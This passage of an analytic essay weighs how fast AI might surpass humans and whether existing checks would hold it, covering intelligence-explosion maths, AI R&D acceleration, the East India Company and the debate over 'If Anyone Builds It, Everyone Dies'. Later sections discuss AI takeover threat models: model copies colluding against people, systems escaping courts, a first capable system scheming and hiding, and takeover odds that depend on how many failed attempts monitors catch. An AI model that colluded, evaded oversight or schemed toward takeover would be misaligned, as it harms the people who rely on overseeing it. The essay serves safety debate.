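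The comparison that bears most directly on collective intelligence is also the weakest statistically. On four of the 35 hard questions that attracted comments, a commenter gave the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. But in another part of the study GPT-5.2 got three of the same 35, so differences of this size mean very little. When Li and colleagues showed the discussions to nine models, with explicit answers removed, three did better than without them, five did worse and one did the same.

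Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and the silence on MoltBook supports them. But that silence is weak evidence about what an automated company could do, because the agents on MoltBook were not organised to work together as a firm's employees are. The agents that formalised Wiles's proof, by contrast, had a common goal and a shared plan.

Some tasks may not need separate agents, because reasoning models can hold debates internally. Evans and others found such debates and named them "societies of thought" (January 2026). They liken each one to the transcript of a town hall meeting and say it lacks the hierarchy and division of labour of an effective group. They would like to see models run several lines of debate in parallel. A perspective that could not solve a problem might then start a smaller debate.

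A debate inside one model is attractive for serial tasks because all the perspectives share the same record of what has happened so far, whereas a committee has to spend part of its time telling its members what they missed. Human organisations cannot hold a committee's discussion in one person's head, so AI systems may avoid one of their limits this way. But the model still has to work through the steps in order.

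Groups of AI agents have some of the same problems as human groups. They can lose track of a project, pass errors to one another and waste effort on messages. Genewein and colleagues also warn of "persuasion cascades", in which a bad idea spreads because each agent convinces the next, and of agents that feed false information to the rest. But the agents' owners can change the whole organisation as soon as it stops working.

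### How much of DeepMind's standard AI has met

Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence compares AI with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. Nobody can test this directly, but it is easier to tell which results do not meet the standard. Thirty thousand programmers could certainly translate Bun within ten years, and thirty thousand mathematicians could very probably put Wiles's proof into a form that a computer can check. AI did these tasks much faster and more cheaply than an organisation would, but a large enough organisation could also do them.

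The standard also requires the work to take about a tenth of the time that the experts would need. The evidence for this is better, because the agents' 11 days would be quick enough if the mathematicians took at least four months.

The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger candidate for meeting the condition on ability, because mathematicians had failed to solve it for 167 years. But only a small part of the profession was working on it at any time, and never as one coordinated group with a ten-year plan. Masullo's manuscript may also turn out to show that one person without AI was close to solving it. It seems likely that AI, with some human guidance, has now solved at least one mathematical problem that DeepMind's imaginary experts would not have solved, but there is no way to test this.

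A superintelligence must also succeed *reliably*. In September OpenAI set its model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems and announced a proof of one. In October it released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams, so luck cannot explain its record. But a list of proofs does not show how often AI fails unless it also gives the number of attempts.

Breadth is the condition furthest from being met, since the standard covers virtually every field of human activity. AI's achievements do extend well beyond mathematics, including into computer security. Genewein and colleagues list the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, which thousands of programmers had worked on. Each flaw could let somebody with limited access to a computer gain wider control of it. Such discoveries matter more for power than work on prime numbers does,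 because attackers can use the flaws and defenders have to find all the serious ones.

The same list includes a more modest example from medicine, in which groups of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and rank them through tournaments. The agents can do this faster than a research institute, but a laboratory still has to test whether the winning drug works.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". The cases so far fit that description, since computers can check proofs, run translated programs and confirm that a security flaw exists. Williams raises the possibility that AI's ability does not extend much beyond such tasks, and that it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

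Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that current methods lack some abilities that even human-level AI needs, including the ability to keep learning from experience and to make robust decisions in settings that respond to what the system does. Organisations need both every day. A new airliner, for example, takes years to design, regulators and customers react along the way, and the company learns whether its strategy was right long after it has spent the money. No group of AI agents has yet run a large manufacturer through a cycle like that, and it would take years to test whether one could.

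## How fast AI crosses the human range, and whether it will speed up

Organisations competing with AI have time to adapt if it takes decades to go from mediocre human performance to the best, but not if it takes days. So far, the time taken has fallen between these extremes, but people did nearly all the research on AI during that period, and that has begun to change.

### The village idiot and Einstein

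Yudkowsky places the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, with the animals far behind. On this view, the difference between two people must be small on such a scale because human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of different species. Many people instead picture Einstein about as far beyond the village idiot as the idiot is beyond a chimpanzee.

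Scott Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's picture with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. On the ordinary picture, we would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's picture, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

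Such a leap needs no gap in the line, only that people occupy a very short stretch of it.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* tested the idea against tasks at which machines had already overtaken people. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. At that rate, about 38 points a year, going from beginner (around 800) to champion would take more than fifty years. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994.

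Progress in Go was much faster near the top of the human range. Alexander had earlier pointed out that as of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and that six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Both sides can cite Go as evidence, since decades of gradual progress came before this jump.

AI Impacts admits that its best evidence comes from board games, which may be unusual. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives a reason why more general AI might cross the human range faster. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubles. A very rough calculation from the correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests that a human brain would gain about 300 points per doubling. To gain 1,500 points from hardware alone, a chess program would need 25 to 50 doublings, while a system that improved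 as brains do would need five. Grace calls each correlation behind the 300-point figure problematic, so the estimate shows at most that crossing times in chess need not apply to every kind of machine.

### Why the range might be wide

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's reasoning and the data persuasive, and tried four ways to reconcile them.

AI Impacts offers one explanation for why people with nearly the same brain design can perform very differently, just as people with nearly the same legs run at very different speeds. Everybody carries some harmful mutations, and breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse. But engineers can't infer how hard it is to improve a design from how easy it is to damage. Alexander thought this explanation left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between that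 person and Einstein.

He suggested that perhaps brains are specialised for other things, and most people play chess by a clumsy workaround. He compared them to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is slow no matter how fast the computer is. A chess master may have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. Driving is a problem for this theory because it seems to use exactly the abilities that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars had spent years stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

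A third possibility is that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and their average falls within the human range. A self-driving car, for example, has excellent reflexes but copes badly with ice. Alexander found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers pointed out that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. If researchers mostly study tasks on which machines are near the human level, they will find that machines spend a long time there.

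The last possibility is that the human range really is wide. Alexander imagined an IQ scale for all animals on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to go from zero to chimpanzee level and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein. That is reassuring, but Alexander noted that evolution would have had to go from 20 to 200 in a very short time, so intelligence might be easy to increase once somebody knows how.

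The drawings also depend on what the line measures. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have improved steadily when measured in Elo points but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are reasonable, and a gap that looks small on one can look huge on the other. But the number of years a program takes to go from beginner level to champion level is the same on either scale, so Yudkowsky's picture is easiest to test as a prediction about time.

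### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that recent years had shown the idea of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and blamed this partly on youthful idealism, but said that his peers had offered a clear bet on the question and he had won it. He put the distance at less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or at most a little over five years. He also thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

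People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One reader thought the drawing was only ever meant to show that the differences among familiar minds reveal little about how much smarter a mind could be, and that nothing since had contradicted this. Yudkowsky clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He had not thought anyone disputed that a mind could be much smarter than Einstein.

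Others felt that five years was still a large retreat from Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that AI's ability would rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A participant who had worked at his institute remembered the claim as saying that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months, and thought that many of the group's other predictions had depended on it. A defender answered that the drawing might describe what happens after AI reaches true general intelligence, which language models had not reached. That could be right, but then no evidence from language models could count against the drawing.

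AI has since crossed the human range in mathematics faster than it did in chess, probably several times faster. It took about two and a half years to get from GPT-4o, in May 2024, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. GPT-4o was already better at mathematics than most people, so the full crossing took longer, and it was hundreds of times slower than the single day in Alexander's example.

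The 2025 discussion also included an explanation for why the crossing took years. Language models learn from what people have written, which quickly takes them to roughly the level of the people who wrote it. There is far less writing by geniuses to imitate, so further progress needs new methods, which take researchers time to find. If this is correct, the crossing was slow because of how these models are built, and a system that learned mainly from its own experience might not slow down near the human level. A sceptic replied that models had kept improving steadily as companies used more computing power on them, with no sign of a change of pace where imitation should have run out.

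### How often technology jumps

A jump could still come at any point on the continuum, but AI Impacts describes the base rate of large discontinuities in technology generally as extremely low. Its count of about five verified cases can't be converted into a percentage, because nobody has counted how many times a jump could have happened. Five jumps would be a rate of 10% among 50 technologies, but 0.1% among 5,000.

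Copying software can amplify a jump in AI power that has some other cause, but it doesn't create one. People often cite easy copying as a reason to expect AI to be an exception, since a company with one human-level system can soon have a million. AI Impacts answers that an audio player is just as easy to copy. A new player can spread to every computer in the world, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

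Another reason to expect a sudden leap is that intelligence might rest on one simple idea, which somebody will discover all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, and jumps are still rare. This is a fair answer to the argument from simplicity alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks intelligence is unlike those other discoveries, because the base rate comes from technologies that didn't help invent their own successors.

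Google DeepMind took a similar position, which it calls "approximate continuity", in its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety. The company assumes that general ability will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. It cites the rarity of jumps in other technologies and the fairly steady improvement of AI systems as developers have added computing power. The assumption matters to its safety plans because gradual progress would let researchers find problems in weaker systems before stronger ones exist.

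DeepMind's assumption says nothing about calendar time, however. If AI systems took over AI research, the research effort itself could multiply within months.

### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of recent progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent.

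METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

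METR also excludes work that people could easily split up, so time horizons measure progress on serial work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says it had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave earlier doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the latest rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the historical rate.

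This is a clear acceleration but not a discontinuity. Going from a 1-hour horizon to a 27-hour one takes nearly five doublings, which would have taken about two years and nine months at the historical rate. AI did it in 20 months through a series of models, not one advance, putting it about a year ahead of the old trend. Greenblatt had seen good reasons to expect something more abrupt, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Progress that year was faster than before but included no very large jumps.

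The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from the figures. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. AI is weaker on tasks where answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

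AI has gone from ordinary to outstanding within a few years on work that can be checked. It may still be somewhere between the village idiot and Einstein on work that calls for judgement, although the gap between those two may be too small for this comparison to be meaningful.

### When improvement runs away

In all these trends, people were improving the AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI. Firms are a poor precedent for this because they cannot redesign their employees' brains. In his paper, Ord works out how extreme the resulting growth could be.

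The usual model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ measures the efficiency of AI systems that do AI research, $k$ is a constant and $r$ describes how strongly improvement feeds back. If $r = 1$, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If $r$ is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the curve shoots up to infinity at a definite date.

With the amount of hardware held fixed, the value of $r$ depends on two obstacles:

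$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Here $\lambda$ is less than 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and $\beta$ rises as good ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption about duplicated effort corresponds to $\lambda = 0.75$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 84 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes a little more than six years in total. But if $\beta$ is 1, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

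No one expects any quantity to become infinite, but a model like this is useful if it describes part of the growth well, just as an exponential model describes the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, somebody has to train it, and only then can the successor start on the next one. He calls the time for one trip around this loop the *generation time*. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th trip and $\Delta A_n$ the ability it adds. Growth runs away, in the sense of passing every finite level before some fixed date, exactly when

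$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

The condition on time allows infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite period. Ord names it after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. The condition on ability rules out improvements that shrink so fast that their total stays small.

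The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and every time computers double in speed, so do the artificial researchers. The first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1, and the one after that takes 6 months. After $n$ doublings the time used is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) \text{ years,}$$

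which never exceeds 4. Ten doublings make the computers 1,024 times as fast, with about 34 hours left before the four years are up. All the remaining doublings, without end, fit into those 34 hours.

Now suppose instead that the $n$th doubling takes $2/n$ years. The first two doublings still take 2 years and 1 year, but the next two take 8 months and 6 months. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit. A thousand doublings take about 15 years, and a million take about 29. Ability would grow very fast but would never become infinite. This would be true even if each trip around the loop multiplied ability a billionfold, because only finitely many trips would fit into any given period.

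In both of these loops, the first doubling takes 2 years and the second takes 1, so someone who watched only those two could not tell the loops apart. Ord concludes more generally that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, progress would be speeding up, but growth that kept rising in this way would never reach infinity in a finite time.

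He also thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the system's capability, and the gains soon run out. Training a better underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the development process, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off.

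This makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but it is not very reassuring. Ord points out that even without a runaway, if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade's progress every year.

### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than the amount of code its researchers write.

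OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000.

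These results are much weaker than METR's. The best public model METR has tested has an even chance of completing a 27-hour task, while OpenAI's agents had slightly less than an even chance on tasks of about three hours, a ninth as long. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent reliability and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

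METR would predict part of the gap, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real research depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people's code. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. But Naam is right to give the internal figures more weight, because whether AI can improve AI depends on how well it does the messy tasks.

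The failures limit how fast the whole research loop can run. If AI did three-quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most four times as fast.

Anthropic may be further along. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase.

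Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Several forecasters nevertheless moved their predictions earlier. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough during 2027 for a company to prefer it to an entire staff of the best human researchers. In August, the group member who expected the fastest progress gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

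That "if" is the point in dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will do all AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, but only moderately towards an explosion, because the loop has three links:

1. Better AI has to provide more research labour. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes this link much stronger than he had believed.
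2. More labour has to produce more effective research. He had to give some ground here, because progress had doubled without a matching increase in the growth of computing power. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still hold them back later.
3. More research has to produce better AI. The evidence strengthened this link a little.

Davidson's caution seems justified. A doubling of speed shows that the loop works at its current strength, but, as in Solomonoff's example, the first few turns don't show whether later ones will keep getting shorter. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

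MacAskill's best guess is somewhat higher. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at the current rate. He gives a much larger explosion a probability of 10 to 20 per cent, and says he could completely change his mind. With the same speedup, forty years of chess progress would have taken eight to thirteen years, which would have surprised everyone without overwhelming them. But when AI research began to accelerate, it was already moving much faster than chess had.

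### What a lead is worth

Faster progress also changes how far apart competitors are. Suppose two developers follow the same curve, one of them two months behind. If ability doubles every $T$ months, the leader's ability is always

$$2^{2/T}$$

times its rival's. The lead in months stays the same, but its value rises steeply as the doubling time falls.

| Doubling time | Leader's ability relative to its rival's |
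|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times |
| 3.6 months (METR's current estimate for time horizons) | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 months (the same trend, four times as fast) | 4.7 times |
| 1 week | over 400 times |

The third row is the middle of MacAskill's range. A factor of 4.7 is a serious advantage, but few people would expect it to let one developer overcome everyone else combined. A decisive advantage from a two-month lead looks plausible only if the doubling time falls to about a week. Ord thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

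The formula holds only if the follower learns nothing from the leader and the doubling continues. But the follower might copy published results, hire the leader's staff or steal the model. And if progress levels off, as Ord expects it eventually would, the follower reaches the same plateau two months later and the ratio falls back to 1. A leader with an enormous advantage would then have a few weeks to use it.

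The most serious difficulty is choosing what to put into the formula. A lead of 1.5 times in the number of artificial workers is easy to understand, because it means the leader has 50% more workers. A lead of 1.5 times in time horizon means that the leader's system has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task when its rival's has a 50% chance of completing an 18-hour one. Knowing this helps very little in predicting who would win a conflict.

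Ord compares time horizons to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. To have an even chance of finishing 27 hours' work, it needs about a 97.5 per cent chance of getting through each hour without one. The rival with the 18-hour horizon has about a 96.2 per cent chance. Doubling the leader's horizon to 54 hours requires only 98.7 per cent, and an infinite horizon just means 100 per cent.

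A system could therefore reach an infinite time horizon without becoming infinitely intelligent. It would never fail at the kind of software task METR sets, but it might still be slow to learn from new experience or have no original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A long time horizon also doesn't give a system money, allies, factories or legal rights.

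Small differences in reliability can still matter a lot in long projects. On a 100-hour task, the leader in this example would succeed about 8 per cent of the time and its rival about 2 per cent. That difference might give the leader a useful advantage if it were trying to break into a power company's network and the rival were defending it. But METR's tasks give almost no indication of which system would be better at persuading a parliament to change a law.

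## Whether gradual progress and existing checks would keep AI under control

Suppose AI improves gradually, overtaking the best human experts and then the largest companies, with no clear moment at which it passes either. People might still stay in charge, either because the checks that restrain powerful organisations also restrain AI, or because people have time to learn from their mistakes with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

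### What restrains a firm

Grace's argument from corporations relies on the fact that firms have not taken over. Arbital attributes this partly to the fact that a corporation has to deal with rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners it needs. All of these consist of people who think as fast as its managers do.

A company also needs its staff to cooperate. Suppose it plans a serious crime that requires 50 employees, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling the police. The chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8 per cent. If software takes over 45 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining five cooperate is about 77 per cent. So automation can gradually remove this check while the company's ordinary business looks much the same.

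An AI model might refuse as well. But 45 copies of one model wouldn't decide independently. If one copy agreed to help, the others probably would too. In a fully automated firm, any refusal would therefore depend on how that one model behaves.

A court could still fine or imprison the owners of an automated firm. This gives them a reason to supervise the firm, but it can't prevent a crime they couldn't have foreseen. A court could also order the AI system's deletion or seize its money. That might deter a system that wanted to keep running, unless it expected to escape detection or the court's reach. Laws against treason have the same weakness, because they can't punish plotters whose coup succeeds.

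Rivals of similar strength are probably a better check, and gradual progress makes such rivals more likely, because a lead of a few months gives less of an advantage when ability grows slowly. But rivals protect people only if some of them take people's side. Firms sometimes form cartels against their customers, and AI systems might likewise collude against people. They would need to trust one another, which could be hard for systems built by competing companies but easier for copies of one model.

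Governments are stronger than firms and, as Miles pointed out, can sometimes act fast enough to deal with them. But a regulator that takes three months to investigate cannot keep up with software that moves its operations abroad in an afternoon. Regulators could use AI too, but then people would be relying on one AI system to control another.

### The East India Company in Bengal

These checks have failed before, even against a firm made of people. Merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600, and for a century and a half it mostly traded in Asia. On 23 June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, about 3,100 Company troops, about two-thirds of them Indian, defeated roughly 50,000 under the nawab, the province's ruler. The Company had also made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held back his men and became the new nawab. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted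 the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, though the nawab kept formal responsibility for law and order.

Drought and crop failure led to a famine in 1769 and 1770. It affected some 30 million people, and estimates of deaths range from one million to ten million. The Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died.

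The Company's managers had ordinary human interests, but they were not the ones who starved. Personal liability did little to restrain them either. Robert Clive, who commanded at Plassey, received £234,000 from the new nawab. Parliament investigated him, declared in 1773 that he had done his country great service, and let him keep the money. The British government also had a financial reason to be lenient, since the Company had paid it £400,000 a year from 1767.

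Slow supervision helped the East India Company's men in India. A letter between Calcutta and London took about six months, so the directors learned of most decisions too late to change them.

Parliament passed a law to regulate the Company in 1773, 16 years after Plassey, when the Company needed a loan to survive. The law didn't work well, and another in 1784 gave the government more control. The Crown took over in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers. The Company's need for human staff did check its power, but only after a century, and an army of machines might never have rebelled.

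The East India Company did not owe its success to superior intelligence, so its case is evidence about checks rather than about the effects of intelligence. The Company also never threatened Britain, which was always strong enough to abolish it. Bengal's position was more like the one people fear with AI. The Company had grown there for generations as a useful trading partner, and some of the most powerful people in the province helped it take over. If humanity as a whole were in that position, no stronger government could step in later.

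### States as the better comparison

By 1765 the East India Company was behaving much like a state, which supports an objection to Grace's use of companies as her example. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the right comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. The United States and China are far stronger than any company, and companies look harmless partly because governments don't let them have nuclear weapons.

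The record of states is much less comforting. Several governments have killed millions of people, and some have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. But no government has ruled everybody or lasted forever. States restrain one another, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building.

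Comparing AI to states instead of firms therefore doesn't settle whether powerful agents stay under control. But it shows that when no higher authority exists, the checks that matter are rivals of similar strength and the need for human cooperation. Both could weaken as AI improves, even if it improves smoothly.

### One chance or several

Weak checks might be enough if people had several chances to strengthen them. Whether people would get those chances was a central issue in the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and that the attempt will fail with anything like present methods.

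Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, objected that this certainty depends on a radical break between present systems and superintelligence. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Researchers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems and apply the lessons to slightly stronger ones.

Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MacAskill made a similar criticism, claiming that the book relies on a discontinuity in ability. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, MacAskill called an AI takeover a serious danger, perhaps 1 to 40 per cent likely. He favours trying many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He asked how anyone could be confident that all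 present work will be insufficient, even with help from roughly human-level AI and the extra time gained by controlling such systems.

The book's defenders deny that its argument depends on a sudden leap. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until after it has won. He agrees that slow progress would help and that present research is relevant, but he doubts the research will be enough. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. People already know a lot about spacecraft, but they would still get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

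If AI becomes strong enough to take over, some system must be the first that could succeed. Harms argues that people might learn something from defeating a weaker system, but they would not gain experience with one that can win. A system that cannot win also has little reason to try, so the first dangerous system might be the first to put much effort into scheming. AI behaviour would then change suddenly without a sudden change in ability, as in Yudkowsky's example of a system that acts only once it can hide everything.

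Harms is right that practising on weaker systems is different from facing the real test, but that does not show how useful the practice is. A surgeon may get only one chance to operate on the king, but a hundred earlier operations on other people help a great deal if kings have the same anatomy. To justify the certainty of the book's title, its defenders have to show that the first system able to win will differ from its predecessors in ways that make most of the practice useless. The system could differ in its incentives rather than its ability, so Collier's word "discontinuity" is somewhat too narrow. But she is right that the certainty is justified only if there is some important break between that system and earlier ones.

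In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier questions his idea that AI can take over once it reaches a fixed level of ability. "Taking over the world is a two-place function", she writes, meaning that whether an AI can do it depends on the world as well as the AI. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow rounds of experiments. She expects a wide range of abilities at which AI outdoes human experts but still can't overcome humanity on its own, with the outcome in that range depending on how people and other AI systems respond.

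Let $a(t)$ be the ability of the strongest hostile AI system at time $t$, and let $d(t)$ be the ability it would need to defeat everybody else. It can take over when

$$a(t) \geq d(t).$$

Suppose the AI's power $a$ starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, while the world's defences $d$ start at 100. If the defences never improve, the AI catches up in five years. If they improve by 6 points a year, it takes twelve and a half years, and if they improve by 10, the AI never catches up. Smooth curves can still cross, as Harms says, but when they cross depends on both curves.

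Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a reason to expect $d$ to change. He argued that superintelligence will probably arrive in a world that earlier AI has transformed, where researchers have had much more practice with systems that do things nobody intended. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that people might use systems that are not yet strongly superhuman for safety research. Mowshowitz agrees that even months at this stage could help a lot if people use the time well, but he thinks the pace is fast enough that we still effectively get only one attempt.

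AI systems that come before superintelligence could also make the world easier to conquer. A country that has handed its power stations and army to AI systems has fewer alternatives if those systems turn against it. Using AI for defence works only if the defending systems are trustworthy, and untrustworthy AI is the problem this defence was supposed to solve.

### How many steps a takeover needs

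Mowshowitz reports a related objection to the book from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argues that a takeover should be very unlikely because it requires many unlikely things to go right. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story makes several attempts and has backup plans, so it does not have to succeed every time.

Suppose a takeover has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 70 per cent chance of success. If the AI gets only one attempt at each, its chance of completing all ten is about 3 per cent. If it can retry until people catch it, the answer depends on $c$, the chance that people notice a failed attempt and shut it down. Its overall chance is then

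$$\left(\frac{0.7}{1 - 0.3(1-c)}\right)^{10}.$$

If people catch 90 per cent of failures, the AI has about a 4 per cent chance. If they catch only 20 per cent, it has about a 44 per cent chance. Marcus's argument is therefore good if monitoring is good, and poor if it isn't. (The calculation also assumes that people can shut the system down once they catch it, which becomes less safe to assume as the system gains power.)

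### What weaker systems have taught so far

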